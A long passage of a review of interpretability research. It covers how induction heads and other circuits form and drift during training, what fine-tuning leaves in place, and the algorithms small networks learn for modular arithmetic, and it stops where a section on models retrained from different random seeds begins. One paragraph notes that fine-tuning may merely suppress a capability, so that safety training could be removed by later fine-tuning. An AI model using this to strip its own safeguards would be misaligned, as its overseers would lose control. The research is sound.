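To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could match against a blend of a token and the one before it. This meant an induction head no longer needed a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With this change, even one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small models without MLP blocks, ablating the induction heads at any point in training after they formed removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no such ablations for their large models, and only about 15 checkpoints of each.

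The mechanism may change after the transition even if the score stays constant. The model keeps getting better at predicting the 50th token, so maintaining the same gap at the 500th becomes harder and may require additional mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore thought the case for induction heads was stronger at the transition than at the end of training.

Later research on small models confirmed the abrupt start and began to explain its timing. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a sudden drop in loss, almost to zero, just as the induction circuit forms. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that the time until an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length would make the head take about four times as long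 to appear, so when a circuit forms depends partly on how developers set up the training.

### Four tasks over 300 billion tokens

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct test of whether circuits survive further training. They used the Pythia models, each saved 154 times over 300 billion tokens of training. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured only performance in larger ones, up to 12 billion.

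The tasks were IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and a pronoun task, in which the model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he". At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues scored the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest set of top-scoring edges that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters no longer sped up learning, and on IOI the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned about as fast as the one with 160 million. Once a model had learned a task, it rarely got much worse at it. The heads that earlier studies had linked to these tasks appeared with the ability or just before it. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, much as Olsson and colleagues had found, and name movers formed between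 2 and 8 billion.

However, individual heads changed function during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Head 9 in layer 5 was the model's main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, as head 0 in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance stayed about the same throughout. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may be one reason, but they didn't test this.

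They then checked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, using only IOI because its circuit was the best understood. Pythia's algorithm has the same three main steps as GPT-2 small's, which are detecting the repeated name, S-inhibition and name moving. But Pythia's copy-suppression heads help with the last step by lowering the logit of the wrong name, whereas GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the logit of the right one. Pythia-160M also doesn't use duplicate-token heads.

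For each step they calculated how much of the effect came from heads of the expected type:

share = effect of ablating the heads of the expected type / effect of ablating all heads that feed into the step

If all the heads feeding into the name movers have a combined effect of 2 on the logit difference, and the S-inhibition heads account for 1.2 of it, their share is 60%. Tigges and colleagues identified the heads again at each checkpoint, by their effect on the output and by tests of what they copy or attend to, so the share could stay high even if different heads were performing S-inhibition.

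In the models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, heads of recognised types generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect at each step of the algorithm, and more than 70% at the last step. None of these shares shifted dramatically when heads swapped roles. So the algorithm persisted while some of its parts changed, and the larger models used much the same algorithm as the smallest. The measure could still miss changes, because a share of 55% means that almost half of the effect at that step comes from heads of no recognised type, and those heads could be doing something quite different at a later checkpoint.

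Tigges and colleagues also measured how much the circuits' components overlapped from one checkpoint to the next on all four tasks. Circuits in larger models were generally more stable, while those in the two smallest models fluctuated a lot. The pronoun circuit could change considerably even late in training. Overall, the circuits grew more similar to their final versions as training went on, though they gained and lost components at every checkpoint.

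Some of this movement is probably noise, since repeated searches of an unchanged model also return different circuits. The changes in what individual heads do are better established, because the scores for copying names and for naming the next item come from a head's own weights and don't depend on which edges the search selected.

Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. Because this range includes just six Pythia sizes, only the 0.9 correlation would pass the usual test of statistical significance. Tigges and colleagues think larger models spread the same role over more heads instead of giving each head a more specialised one. A researcher who moves to a larger model may then find a familiar algorithm but have many more heads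 to identify.

These results may not generalize beyond the tasks and models studied. All the tasks were simple enough for small models, and harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. All the models came from one family, with the same training data and much the same architecture. Most of them also reached about the same final performance on these tasks, so a new algorithm would have had little left to improve. A skill that keeps improving throughout training would be a harder test of whether the algorithm stays the same.

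### Why models of different sizes learn skills at the same time

Tigges and colleagues see the shared timing as evidence for a theory of how models learn, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. The theory tries to explain how a language model's average loss can fall smoothly and predictably as the model grows or trains for longer, even though particular abilities often appear suddenly.

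Michaud and colleagues suppose that what a model can learn comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or an algorithm such as addition, and a model has either learned it or not. Some quanta help with more predictions than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The theory also assumes that the frequency of use follows a power law. If quantum k is the k-th most used, the probability that a random prediction needs it is

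pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If each prediction depends on at most one quantum, and each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount where it applies, then a model that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of

L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^−α

Researchers observe this kind of smooth curve, although each step along it is a sudden jump. In a network that can hold only a limited number of quanta, n is proportional to the number of parameters, so the loss falls with model size at the same rate α.

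The link to timing requires one more assumption, which is that the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often the data calls for it. If the first quantum takes T steps, then quantum k takes

T · k^(α+1)

For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083, which would mean that the tenth quantum takes about 12 times as long to learn as the first. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so models of any size trained on the same text should learn common skills at about the same point, and larger models should go on to learn more of the rarer ones. The Pythia models roughly fit this pattern. For example, the previous-token heads that Trott studied began to form at about 2 billion tokens in four model sizes.

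Michaud and colleagues showed that the mechanism can work on a dataset they built to have the right structure. It had 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, with some much more common than others. The network's loss on any one subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly.

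Language models fit the theory less neatly. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several. They interpret this as a sign that most predictions depend on several quanta, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to test. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. It offers alternative models that keep the idea of discrete skills but change the assumptions about how long each skill takes to learn.

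Even if the theory is right, it supports only part of what circuit researchers hope for. It gives a reason to expect models with the same training data to acquire the same skills in a similar order. But it doesn't predict which heads will implement a skill, or whether the same heads will still implement it after another 100 billion tokens of training. It also assumes that a model never loses a skill it has learned.

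### Heads that change jobs

The Pythia training runs were short by later standards. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia 1B with two models trained for much longer, OLMo 1B on 3 trillion tokens and OLMoE on 5 trillion. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token through only a few of its many MLP sub-networks, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time.

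Xu gave the models random text in which a token A was followed by B and later appeared again. A head counted as an induction head if, at the second A, it attended to B at least 50 times as much as to a typical other position. Such heads appeared early in all three models, at about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia, at 10 billion in OLMo and by 20 billion in OLMoE, whose developers published no earlier checkpoint. Two-thirds of OLMo's final induction heads already met this threshold after 0.3% of training, and about the same share of Pythia's did after 2%.

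Nevertheless, the set of heads that first passed the test overlapped little with the set that passed it at the end. The Jaccard index between them was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. Each set contains only a few heads, so adding or removing one changes the index considerably, but it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu tried cutoffs from 30 to 100. The sets also changed in different ways despite the similar values. In OLMo, heads joined the original set and none left. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at the start attended 165 and 156 times as much to B as to other positions, and by the end these figures had fallen to 3 and 1.

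A head that has lost the attention pattern of an induction head could still contribute to induction, so Xu ablated the heads that had lost it. In Pythia, ablating them soon after they formed lowered accuracy on the random text by 10.2 percentage points, but ablating them at the end of training made no meaningful difference. By then they were in effect no longer part of the circuit and had become attention sinks, which put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains.

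In OLMoE, removing the dropped heads still lowered accuracy by 4 points at the end of training. The head whose ratio had fallen from 156 to 1 accounted for 3.1 points by itself. It had become a duplicate-token head. Finding the earlier occurrence of a token is one step of induction, so the head apparently now performed a different step in the same circuit. The models' accuracy on this test was only about 4–5% by then, so Xu compared each result with the effect of ablating random heads in the same layers. The 3.1-point loss was well outside the range of those random ablations.

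Looking only at attention patterns would therefore have overstated how much the circuit changed in OLMoE, though not in Pythia. Xu had only one training run of each model and saw the change to duplicate-token heads only in OLMoE, so it's unclear how common that change is.

Attention sinks were the exception to the turnover, since no head that became a sink later stopped being one. But most sinks appeared long after the induction heads. In OLMo, sinks rose from 7% to 70% of all heads between 117 and 264 billion tokens. A map of the model's heads made at 100 billion tokens would soon have been out of date, even though the model could already do induction.

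*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found similar turnover in factual recall. The study tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B on completing 160 facts, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". For each checkpoint, it traced which components contributed to each token and grouped them by how widely they contributed. General heads were active across whole sentences, while answer-specific heads contributed almost only to the answers of individual facts.

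General heads were fairly stable, with a 95% chance of still being general at the next checkpoint. Answer-specific heads had only a 48% chance of keeping their role, and 29% became inactive. The set of answer-specific heads at 838 billion tokens had a Jaccard index of just 0.2 with the set in the finished model, although the finished model had trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens. Roles kept changing after the model knew most of the answers. It got 80% of places right by 104 billion tokens and first reached 80% on people's names at 293 billion.

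These figures probably exaggerate the instability somewhat, because a head counts as changing role whenever its score crosses a 10% cutoff. Hakimi and colleagues report that other reasonable cutoffs gave the same overall trends. But they did no ablations, so they can't say how many of the changes affected the answers, or whether the algorithm for recalling facts changed too. The turnover fits Li and Subramani's finding that, in a smaller OLMo model, the share of a circuit common to different examples declined during training.

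MLP blocks looked steadier than attention heads, and most of them stayed general throughout. This may be partly an artefact of treating each block as a single unit. A block contains thousands of neurons, so it will contribute to almost every token even if the neurons inside it change roles.

### In-context learning that appears and then fades

In most of these cases the ability itself lasted, but Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found a setting in which it didn't. They trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, to predict the label of the last character. The same kind of character always appeared earlier in the sequence with its label, so the model could find the match and copy its label. Each kind of character also had the same label throughout training, so the model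 could memorise the labels instead.

To see which strategy a model was using, they replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random for each sequence. Memorized labels don't help on this test, so the model has to copy the answer from the context. Accuracy rose well above chance, peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings found no decline, but it had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak.

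Making the models deeper didn't prevent the decline. The decline was slower when there were more kinds of characters to memorise, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it. The same rise and fall appeared when token vectors from a language model replaced the characters, but the task was still artificial.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, used a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks to work out what replaced the copying. The final strategy was a hybrid in which the model remembers which label belongs to a character but can give that label only if the label appears somewhere in the context.

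They tested for this by swapping labels. Suppose that during training character X always had label 24 and character Y had label 25, and the model now reads a sequence in which X has 25 and Y has 24. A model that copies from the context will output 25 for X, and one that uses the hybrid strategy will output 24. The models gave the copied label at first and the remembered one later in training.

The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch. Under both strategies, they attend to a label and copy it to the output. In the first layer, heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to the current token instead. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining parts from different checkpoints. When they gave earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training, the models behaved almost exactly as before, except for those from the very start of training. When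 they froze the first layer at some point in training and let the second keep changing, the model's behaviour stopped changing.

Here, important parts persisted while the algorithm changed, the reverse of the IOI result in Pythia. A researcher who checked only that the second-layer induction heads were still present and still copying labels would have wrongly concluded that the circuit was stable.

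The two strategies also depend on each other. They share the second-layer heads, and Singh and colleagues found that copying could emerge quickly only because the hybrid strategy was developing slowly at the same time. When they used the same drawing of a character in the context and the query, instead of two different drawings, the hybrid strategy lost its advantage and copying persisted.

There is little reason to think that in-context learning generally fades in language models. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports that it never faded in some experiments, and that in others it weakened but was still present after millions of steps. The paper attributes fading to memorised answers becoming more accurate than answers from the context. In ordinary text, context helps with some passages and not others, and in Olsson and colleagues' language models the in-context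 score stayed level until the end of training. Still, the toy case shows that further training can replace a working mechanism while the loss keeps improving, which the quantization model doesn't allow for.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Developers usually fine-tune a language model after its main training, for example so that it can hold conversations or do better at mathematics. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how this affects an existing circuit. The model had to track which object is in which box. After reading "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on for seven boxes, it had to complete "Box F contains the".

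They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, counting a head separately at each token position where it acts, and left all the MLP blocks running. They then tested the same circuit in three fine-tuned versions of the model. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of original circuit | Faithfulness |
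|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small update to the weights | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all the weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size got at most 1% right, so the high figures are not just a result of leaving much of the model running. The heads that mattered before fine-tuning still mattered afterwards, but they don't explain all of the improvement in the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic. The full Goat model scored 16 points higher than Llama, while the original heads alone scored only 7 points higher than Llama.

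When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads, including almost all of the original ones. Fine-tuning had thus kept the old circuit and added to it. The old diagram would still be largely correct, but it would omit more than half of the heads now involved.

The fine-tuned models also used the same algorithm as Llama. In Llama, some heads find the position of the right box in the list, others pass this position on, and a last group uses it to fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues tested this by patching in activations from a prompt whose answer was at a different position. If the patched heads carry a position, the model should name the object at that position in the original prompt, and it usually did. The same groups of heads had the same functions in all three fine-tuned models, and the heads that fine-tuning had added to the circuit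 worked the same way.

To find the source of the improvement, they patched activations from Goat into Llama. They ran both models on the same prompt and replaced the output of Llama's object-fetching heads with that of the corresponding heads in Goat. Llama's accuracy rose to Goat's level. This wouldn't have worked if fine-tuning had changed how the model represents objects, because the rest of Llama could not have used the output of Goat's heads.

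This study has the strongest evidence of stability among the studies of later training described here, because both the circuit's parts and its algorithm persisted. However, it covers only one task and three fine-tuned versions of one model, and Prakash and colleagues say that more tasks and models are needed to learn whether the result is typical. None of the three versions went through reinforcement learning, which developers now use extensively on leading models. The arithmetic training was also unrelated to the task of tracking boxes. Fine-tuning that directly rewards a different way of doing the task might change the circuit more.

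Fine-tuning can also suppress a behaviour without removing the mechanism behind it. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found this in controlled experiments with synthetic tasks. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. It typically added a minimal transformation on top, which they call a wrapper, that made the capabilities appear to have changed. When they fine-tuned the model again on a task for which a hidden capability was useful, that capability returned within a few training steps.

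A circuit can therefore remain in a model after the behaviour it produced has disappeared. Jain and colleagues warn that if safety training works by adding a wrapper, someone who fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose could remove the wrapper without meaning to.

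## Small networks trained on arithmetic and algebra

Even the well-studied IOI circuit in Pythia includes heads whose function researchers haven't identified. Researchers can be more certain how small networks trained on a single mathematical task work, because they can run the networks on every possible input, know from mathematics which methods would work, and can account for nearly all of the weights. They have studied addition modulo p the most, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p.

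### Adding with angles

Addition modulo p wraps around at p. On a clock, p is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. A network trained on this task takes two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and outputs a logit for every possible answer c.

One method treats numbers as positions on a circle. Take a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, and does the same for b. The standard formulas for adding angles then give

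cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The remainder takes care of itself, because adding p to a number only turns its angle through k full circles. To score a candidate c, the network combines these two values with the cosine and sine of wc:

logit(c) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is at most 1, and equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. If p is prime, this happens only when c is the right answer.

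Suppose p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, so the answer should be 7 − 5 = 2. Each step is 72°, which puts a at 216° and b at 288°. The cosine of the sum is (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and the sine is (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the position of 2. The logits for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81.

With a larger p, a single frequency gives the right answer a logit only slightly higher than those of the closest wrong answers. At p = 59 and k = 1, the right answer gets 1 and its neighbours get 0.994. Adding up the logits from several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the right answer gets 3 and no wrong answer gets more than 1.94.

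Neel Nanda and colleagues found this method in a transformer trained to add modulo 113. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named it the clock algorithm and showed that networks can also learn a different algorithm for the same task.

### The clock and the pizza

The clock algorithm has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention can do this, because it multiplies what it copies by weights that themselves depend on the tokens. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value. These networks learned the task perfectly too, but apparently by averaging the two points on the circle:

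½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of this midpoint depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. All pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, hence the name.

The network still has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. They are also easy to build from ReLU, the function in these networks' MLP blocks that turns negative numbers into zero, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two algorithms therefore give different logits:

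clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. With p = 5 and k = 1, 3 + 4 and 2 + 0 both equal 2 mod p, but only the clock algorithm gives the two sums the same scores.

| Candidate answer | Clock, either sum | Pizza, 3 + 4 | Pizza, 2 + 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | −0.65 | −0.25 |
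| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **0.81** | **0.31** |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.65 | −0.25 |

Numbers directly opposite each other are the worst case. Modulo 12, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still unreliable, so the network needs several circles to compensate for each other's errors. Zhong and colleagues found that one pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when cut down to a single circle and 91.4% with three. A clock network with three circles got every sum right. In the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits from each circle, and the clock formula for about 75%.

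To find out what makes a network switch algorithms, Zhong and colleagues blended learned attention with constant attention, using a setting α that ran from 0 (all constant) to 1 (all learned). Networks with a low α mostly used the pizza algorithm and those with a high α mostly used the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp change in between. Wider networks needed a higher α to switch to the clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks near the boundary may have used both algorithms at once. All the networks had the same training data, so a modest change in design was enough to change the algorithm.

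These comparisons covered only networks whose number representations formed circles. By a strict test, 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers met this condition, though all had learned the task. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those unexplained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The low percentages suggest that this regularity depends partly on which networks researchers analyse and how strictly they define a circle.

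### A family of solutions for every group

Addition modulo p forms a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which one element changes nothing and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, combined by doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them.

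The algorithm uses representations. In mathematics, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network does three things to combine a and b:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. It scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

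The trace is largest when that last product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. For addition modulo p, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

Each group has a limited set of irreducible representations, which don't split into smaller ones. For addition, they correspond to the frequencies. A network can use any subset that distinguishes all the group's elements. In one S₅ network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Deleting the ρ(ab) part of the more important one raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, higher than the 4.8 from random guessing.

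The representations a network learned varied with the random seed. In 50 networks trained on S₅, the most common were the one-dimensional "sign" representation, which records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one called "standard". Some networks learned others as well or instead, but none learned the six-dimensional one. The order in which networks learned the representations also varied. Transformers used fewer representations than simpler networks did, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

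The evidence against strong universality is better for S₅ than for addition. If p is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other without changing the rules of addition. The task therefore favours no particular frequency, and the choice is about as arbitrary as which of a layer's heads tracks the previous token. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice to the starting weights, with each neuron settling on the frequency whose waves started closest to the right alignment. The representations of S₅, by contrast, differ in size and can't be swapped by relabelling. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how likely training is to select each of them as an open problem.

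### Two explanations of the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, training 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on the reorderings of six objects, but came to a different conclusion. They explained the networks in terms of cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, the reorderings that keep the object in position 1 in place form a smaller group inside S₅, and one of its cosets contains every reordering that moves that object to position 3.

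A neuron can use cosets to check a single fact about the combined reordering, such as whether it moves an object from position 1 to position 5. Suppose the first reordering moves the object from position 1 to position m, and the second moves whatever is in position n to position 5. The combination makes the move exactly when m = n. In an example from the paper, one reordering adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, and the other adds a value from the same scale with its sign reversed, so the two cancel when m = n. A nonzero sum means the object didn't make that move. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of positions, are enough to identify any reordering of five objects. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network also needs partner neurons with the signs reversed.

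Stander and colleagues found that more than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which computes in one neuron what a neuron and its partner compute together, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell. The representation account doesn't predict this. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, whose matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1. They argued that the logits resemble traces only because counting the cosets that two elements share gives a similar pattern.

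The two teams disagreed about the algorithm even though they had complete access to very small networks and a full mathematical theory of the task. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. Their program builds the idealised network that an explanation describes, calculates how far the real network could depart from it, and uses the result to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than trying every input.

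For each of 100 new S₅ networks, the coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0%. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the representation account either, because it doesn't explain how ReLU carries out the multiplication. They proposed a third account, in which neurons use a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves, as the symmetries of a tetrahedron shuffle its four corners. This account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input.

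Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have the structure in the new account if and only if they fit the descriptions by both Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues. Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

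Although the networks shared the same task, architecture and training procedure, even the new account, the best available explanation, gave a guarantee near zero for about half of them. Many of these visibly lacked the structure the account describes, and some had higher loss and larger weights, as if training had stopped at a worse solution.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues admit that some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. But they also showed that the original evidence for the coset account was weaker than it looked. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, the results still appeared to support it.

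### One algorithm for addition

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, the pizza and the solutions in simpler networks are all versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The original theorem gives the conditions under which a number can be recovered from its remainders. For example, if x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it must be one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

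A prime such as 59 has no factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows down the answer in a similar, less exact way. At frequency 17, adding 7 to a number shifts its angle by two full turns plus about 6°, because 17 × 7 = 2 × 59 + 1. A neuron that responds most strongly to 10 will therefore respond almost as strongly to 3 and 17. At frequency 3, the corresponding step is 20, so 10 is grouped with 30 and 49. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets. Each frequency leaves many candidates, but only the right answer is at the centre of the group for every frequency.

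McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of frequencies a network needs is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, and clock, pizza and MLP networks learned about that many. In the first layer after attention, nearly all neurons computed a wave in one input plus a wave in the other. Replacing the neurons with waves fitted to them left accuracy at 100% across a wide range of training settings. However, one-layer networks without trainable embeddings learned every possible frequency. Adding either trainable embeddings or another layer reduced this to a handful, and they don't know why.

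It may seem odd that adding waves can replace the multiplication in the clock algorithm. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that it can, for hidden neurons that compute

ReLU(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))

with random shifts φ₁ and φ₂, if each neuron's output weights follow a wave shifted by φ₁ + φ₂. As the number of neurons grows, the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1.

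Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, applied this analysis to the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms, using 703 networks of each of four designs. They proved that if each neuron's two waves have the same shift, the neurons sharing a frequency encode the midpoint of a and b, as in the pizza algorithm. If the shifts are independent, the neurons encode the two angles separately. Neither case produces the clock's single circle. Networks with ordinary attention encoded something very close to the midpoint, and so did a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

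Their own measurements don't fully support this. Networks with ordinary attention differed significantly from those with constant attention on every comparison, and the paper labels the difference on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures very strong, although its text calls the two designs close. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also had a term that depends directly on a + b, which is what the clock algorithm computes. The pizza and clock networks probably have much more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, with attention adding a varying amount of the clock's multiplication.

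### Whether this rescues universality

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the data in a linked list or a queue. They accept that pizza and clock circuits can compute the algorithm's features in very different ways. They defend universality by describing the networks more abstractly, and their claim is close to the weak universality that Chughtai and colleagues had already reported.

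The abstract claim is still testable, since the number of frequencies could have grown in proportion to the modulus and the neurons could have failed to fit simple waves. Other parts of the claim would be harder to disprove. According to McCracken and colleagues, any neuron with a wave-like response satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so finding such cosets adds little evidence beyond finding waves. Their conjecture that networks learn similar structures for all groups also relies on Stander and colleagues' explanation of the reordering networks, which Wu and colleagues found incomplete. McCracken and colleagues had not tested the groups in between.

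The abstract description omits details that can matter in practice. It doesn't predict that a pizza network is least reliable when a and b are nearly opposite each other, and it doesn't give the particular frequencies that someone would need to know to edit a network. Still, a researcher who knows the algorithm can start by looking for waves and measuring their frequencies.

These results are only indirect evidence about language models, and a poor guide to how much language models vary between seeds. The arithmetic and algebra tasks have several mathematical solutions, some of them exactly interchangeable, while completing a sentence may offer no such choice. Learning many tasks at once may also leave a language model fewer options, as it did for the small networks trained on several logic gates.

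The difficulty of telling whether two circuits differ is more likely to carry over to language models. An earlier study found that transformers trained to multiply modulo p used all frequencies, not the sparse set used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that this difference came from how researchers had ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, the numbers 1 to 6 are all powers of 3, and multiplying two of them adds their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. If researchers list the numbers by exponent, multiplication becomes addition, and the sparse pattern appears. Number theory provides the right order here, but researchers have no comparable theory for most of what language models do.

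## Language models retrained from different random starts

Training the same language model twice is a direct way to find out how much models vary. Two runs with different random seeds start from different weights and often use the training data in a different order, but are otherwise identical. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) treat a new seed as the smallest change a developer can make, so two seeds should produce models about as similar as separately trained models can be. If a circuit doesn't reappear with a new seed, it is unlikely to appear in a new architecture.

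### Attention heads

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained about 1,200 small language models to test whether the same attention heads form in each training run. Of the 26 configurations, 24 had 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and used either Adam or AdamW as the training algorithm. They trained each of the 24 from 50 seeds. The other two configurations were GPT-2 small, the largest model in the study at 124 million parameters, with each algorithm, at five seeds each.

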